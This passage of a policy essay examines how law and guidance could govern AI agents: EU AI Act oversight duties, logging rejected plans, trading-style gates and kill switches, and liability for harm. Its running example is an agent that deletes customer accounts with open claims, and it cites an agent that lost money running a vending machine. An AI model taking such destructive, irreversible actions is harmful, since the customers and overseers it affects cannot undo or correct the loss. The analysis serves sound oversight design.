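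Deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. This addresses the problem of reviewers who see a warning but cannot stop the agent. Providers must enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier's *Automation Bias in the AI Act* describes this division of responsibility as asymmetric. Awareness alone may achieve little, given how often people in the approval experiments accepted harmful actions.

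A forecast can create a legal duty as well as help someone meet one. A deployer must suspend use of a high-risk system and inform the provider and the authorities if it has reason to think that using the system as instructed may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. Repeated forecasts of such harm could give the deployer that reason, and continuing to use the system might then break the law even if nobody was harmed.

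In *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt doubt that these rules suit agents. They argue that the Act assumes each system has stable risks and clear boundaries when it is deployed, and assumes that duties can be divided neatly between providers and deployers. But an agent may use new tools or meet new data after deployment, and the companies involved may each know only part of what it can do. Their example is an Anthropic model that ran a vending machine at the *Wall Street Journal*'s headquarters, lost over $1,000 and gave away a games console. The failure built up over many decisions and could not be explained by any single output. A log could help reconstruct such a failure, but each company might hold only part of the log.

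The AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body for AI, can order companies under its direct supervision to explain their systems and keep any data it needs to assess compliance. It can also fine them for giving incorrect information. A retention order could preserve forecasts that a company would otherwise delete, but only if the company had stored them.

### Guidance written for agents

Official guidance is more specific about agents than the AI Act, but much of it is voluntary. In its 2026 framework, which does not replace existing law, IMDA asks companies to limit an agent's risks before deployment, make people meaningfully accountable, apply technical controls and help users act responsibly. It also advises them to divide duties clearly among their own teams and outside suppliers. A company that followed this advice would have decided beforehand who had to tell the simulator's supplier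 about the claims system.

The 2026 Singapore Consensus includes auditability among its ten principles for managing the risks of agents. It recommends logging rejected plans, which comes closer than the AI Act to requiring a record of simulated alternatives. But the Consensus is an agreement among researchers, companies and officials about good practice and research priorities, so nobody can be fined for ignoring it. Courts sometimes consider widely accepted guidance when they decide what a careful company would have done, so the recommendation could carry some weight in a negligence case.

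Joshi and colleagues report that US bank regulators' April 2026 guidance on model risk does not cover agentic AI, but states that each bank remains responsible for governing the systems the guidance excludes. Banks therefore have less guidance on how to govern these agents. Joshi and colleagues also cite a joint advisory from US and allied cybersecurity agencies, which calls for a durable record of what an agent did and under whose authority. Such a record would help a bank trace who approved an action, but it might not include what the agent expected to happen.

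### Lessons from automated trading

Financial firms have used programs to trade without human approval of each order for decades, and regulators have much more experience with these programs than with AI agents. A US rule adopted in 2010 requires brokers with direct access to a market to control the financial risks of every order. More detailed EU rules have applied since January 2018. Many of their requirements have a possible counterpart in the account deletion:

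| Requirement | For a trading firm | For the company deleting accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Test algorithms before use, in an environment separate from live trading | Rehearse the deletion on a copy without access to the live database |
| Limits before each action | Block orders that exceed set prices, values or volumes | Block deletions above a set number, or of any account with an open claim |
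| Monitoring | Generate alerts within five seconds of a relevant event | Alert an operator before most of the accounts are gone |
| Kill switch | Cancel all outstanding orders immediately | Stop all deletions that have not yet run |
| Records | Keep order records for five years and identify the person or algorithm behind each trading decision | Record each deletion, its grounds and who authorised it |
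| Responsible party | The trading firm answers for its systems, and in the US the broker's chief executive must certify its controls every year | The company names an executive who answers for the agent |

A firm can comply with these limits without explaining why an algorithm chose one trade over another, and standard order records do not include every option the algorithm considered. The rules depend mainly on fixed limits, monitoring and a firm that is held responsible, so regulators have been able to govern fast, autonomous software without requiring it to forecast the consequences of each action.

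Two accidents show how the rules work. On 1 August 2012 the US broker Knight Capital installed new trading software on seven of its eight servers. The eighth still contained old code, which kept sending orders after customers' orders had been filled. In about 45 minutes, Knight turned 212 customer orders into more than four million trades and lost over $460 million. Before the market opened, its computers had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned an error. Nobody acted on them, partly because Knight had not designed them as alerts. The US Securities and Exchange Commission fined Knight $12 million in 2013, in its first case under the 2010 rule.

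The rule did not prevent the accident, but it let the regulator penalise Knight for inadequate controls without proving that anyone had foreseen this particular failure. The emails resemble forecasts that nobody reads, in that they gave investigators useful evidence afterwards but did not stop the trades.

In May 2022 a Citigroup trader in London meant to sell $58 million of shares but created an order for $444 billion. Automatic limits blocked $255 billion of it. The other $189 billion went to a trading algorithm, which sold $1.4 billion before the trader cancelled the order. The trader had received 711 warnings in a single pop-up window, but the window showed only the first 18 lines and allowed the trader to dismiss the warnings without reading the rest. In 2024 two UK regulators fined Citigroup a total of £61.6 million.

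The fixed limits stopped more than half of the order, while the warnings that the trader could dismiss stopped none of it. Zhao and colleagues found a similar difference between gates and optional forecasts in most of their digital tests. Citigroup's case also suggests that a gate needs to block all of a dangerous action.

Like the incidents involving AI agents, these cases cannot show how many accidents the safeguards prevented. The EU's financial markets regulator reviewed the European rules in 2021 and found no fundamental problems, but it did not compare similar markets with and without the rules. The evidence therefore supports only the conclusion that regulators can apply such rules to fast software and use them to penalise a firm when its controls fail.

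The comparison with AI agents is also imperfect. Every order has a price and a quantity, so a firm can set numerical limits that apply in almost any situation. But the harm from deleting an account may depend on a fact in another department's database. If the agent had deleted only the few accounts with open claims, it would have stayed within any limit on the number of deletions. A forecast could detect that kind of harm with the right data, which is one reason simulation might add more to the governance of agents than to the governance of trading.

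Trading firms are also relatively few, need authorisation and often have enough capital to pay for their mistakes, whereas almost anyone can set up an AI agent, as the anonymous operator behind the matplotlib contribution did. Knight bore most of the cost of its accident, which gave it a strong reason to prevent one, but the company in the deletion example might save on storage while its customers bore the loss.

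### Who pays and who could have prevented the harm

A rule can make someone pay for harm without establishing who could have prevented it. The law can assign liability even when the conditions of Tibebu and Shemtaga's theorem are not met, but the party it holds liable may still be a poor choice.

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the cost of an accident should often fall on whoever can avoid it most cheaply. Suppose connecting the agent to the claims system would cost €5,000 a year and prevent €20,000 in expected losses. If the company is liable for those losses, it saves €15,000 by making the connection. The agent's provider cannot make the connection because it does not control the claims system. If only the provider is liable, it could require the company by contract to make the connection, or it could raise its price by €20,000 and leave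 the problem in place. Customers would receive compensation either way, but if the provider only raised its price, they would keep losing their claims.

Where liability is joint and several, a victim can recover full damages from one liable company without working out how each party contributed to the harm. The company that pays has a reason to work this out, because it can seek a contribution from the others at fault. Stored forecasts can help it distinguish the simulator's mistakes from the agent's.

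However, contracts can keep the cost from reaching the party that made the mistake. The EU directive lets a manufacturer waive its right to recover money from a small software supplier whose component was defective. This protects small companies from ruin without reducing the victim's compensation, but it may also give a small simulator supplier less reason to improve its forecasts.

### Forecasts that companies may prefer not to keep

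Companies may also respond to liability by keeping fewer records. In August 2024, US federal judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in internet search, and criticised the company for going to great lengths to avoid leaving a paper trail. For years, Google's internal chat system had deleted many messages after 24 hours by default. There is no comparable evidence yet that companies are discarding agents' forecasts, but a company that sees them as a legal risk could set its software to delete them.

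The law only partly prevents this. US federal courts can penalise a party that loses electronic evidence after it should have expected a lawsuit, but a party can't preserve a forecast that the software never saved. The EU directive similarly requires defendants to disclose only evidence that they have. A defendant that never stored a forecast might avoid the presumption for failing to disclose it, unless another law required the defendant to keep a log.

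A company with an accurate simulator and a working gate would want to keep its forecasts to prove that it took care, and might need them to rebut a presumption that its product was defective. A company whose simulator often missed harm would have more to fear from keeping its records. If record-keeping is voluntary, the surviving forecasts may therefore come disproportionately from the better systems and make simulation look more reliable than it is.

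Legislators could require companies to keep the original forecasts for irreversible actions, while protecting some of the companies' analysis after an accident from disclosure in lawsuits. US healthcare law has made a similar distinction since 2005. Hospitals can share certain analyses of medical errors with specialist safety organisations without having to disclose them to people who sue, but the patient's original medical record has no such protection. In the case of the deleted accounts, a similar rule would let the customers see the forecast and what the agent did, while the company's engineers could discuss why the simulator failed without creating evidence for a lawsuit against their employer.
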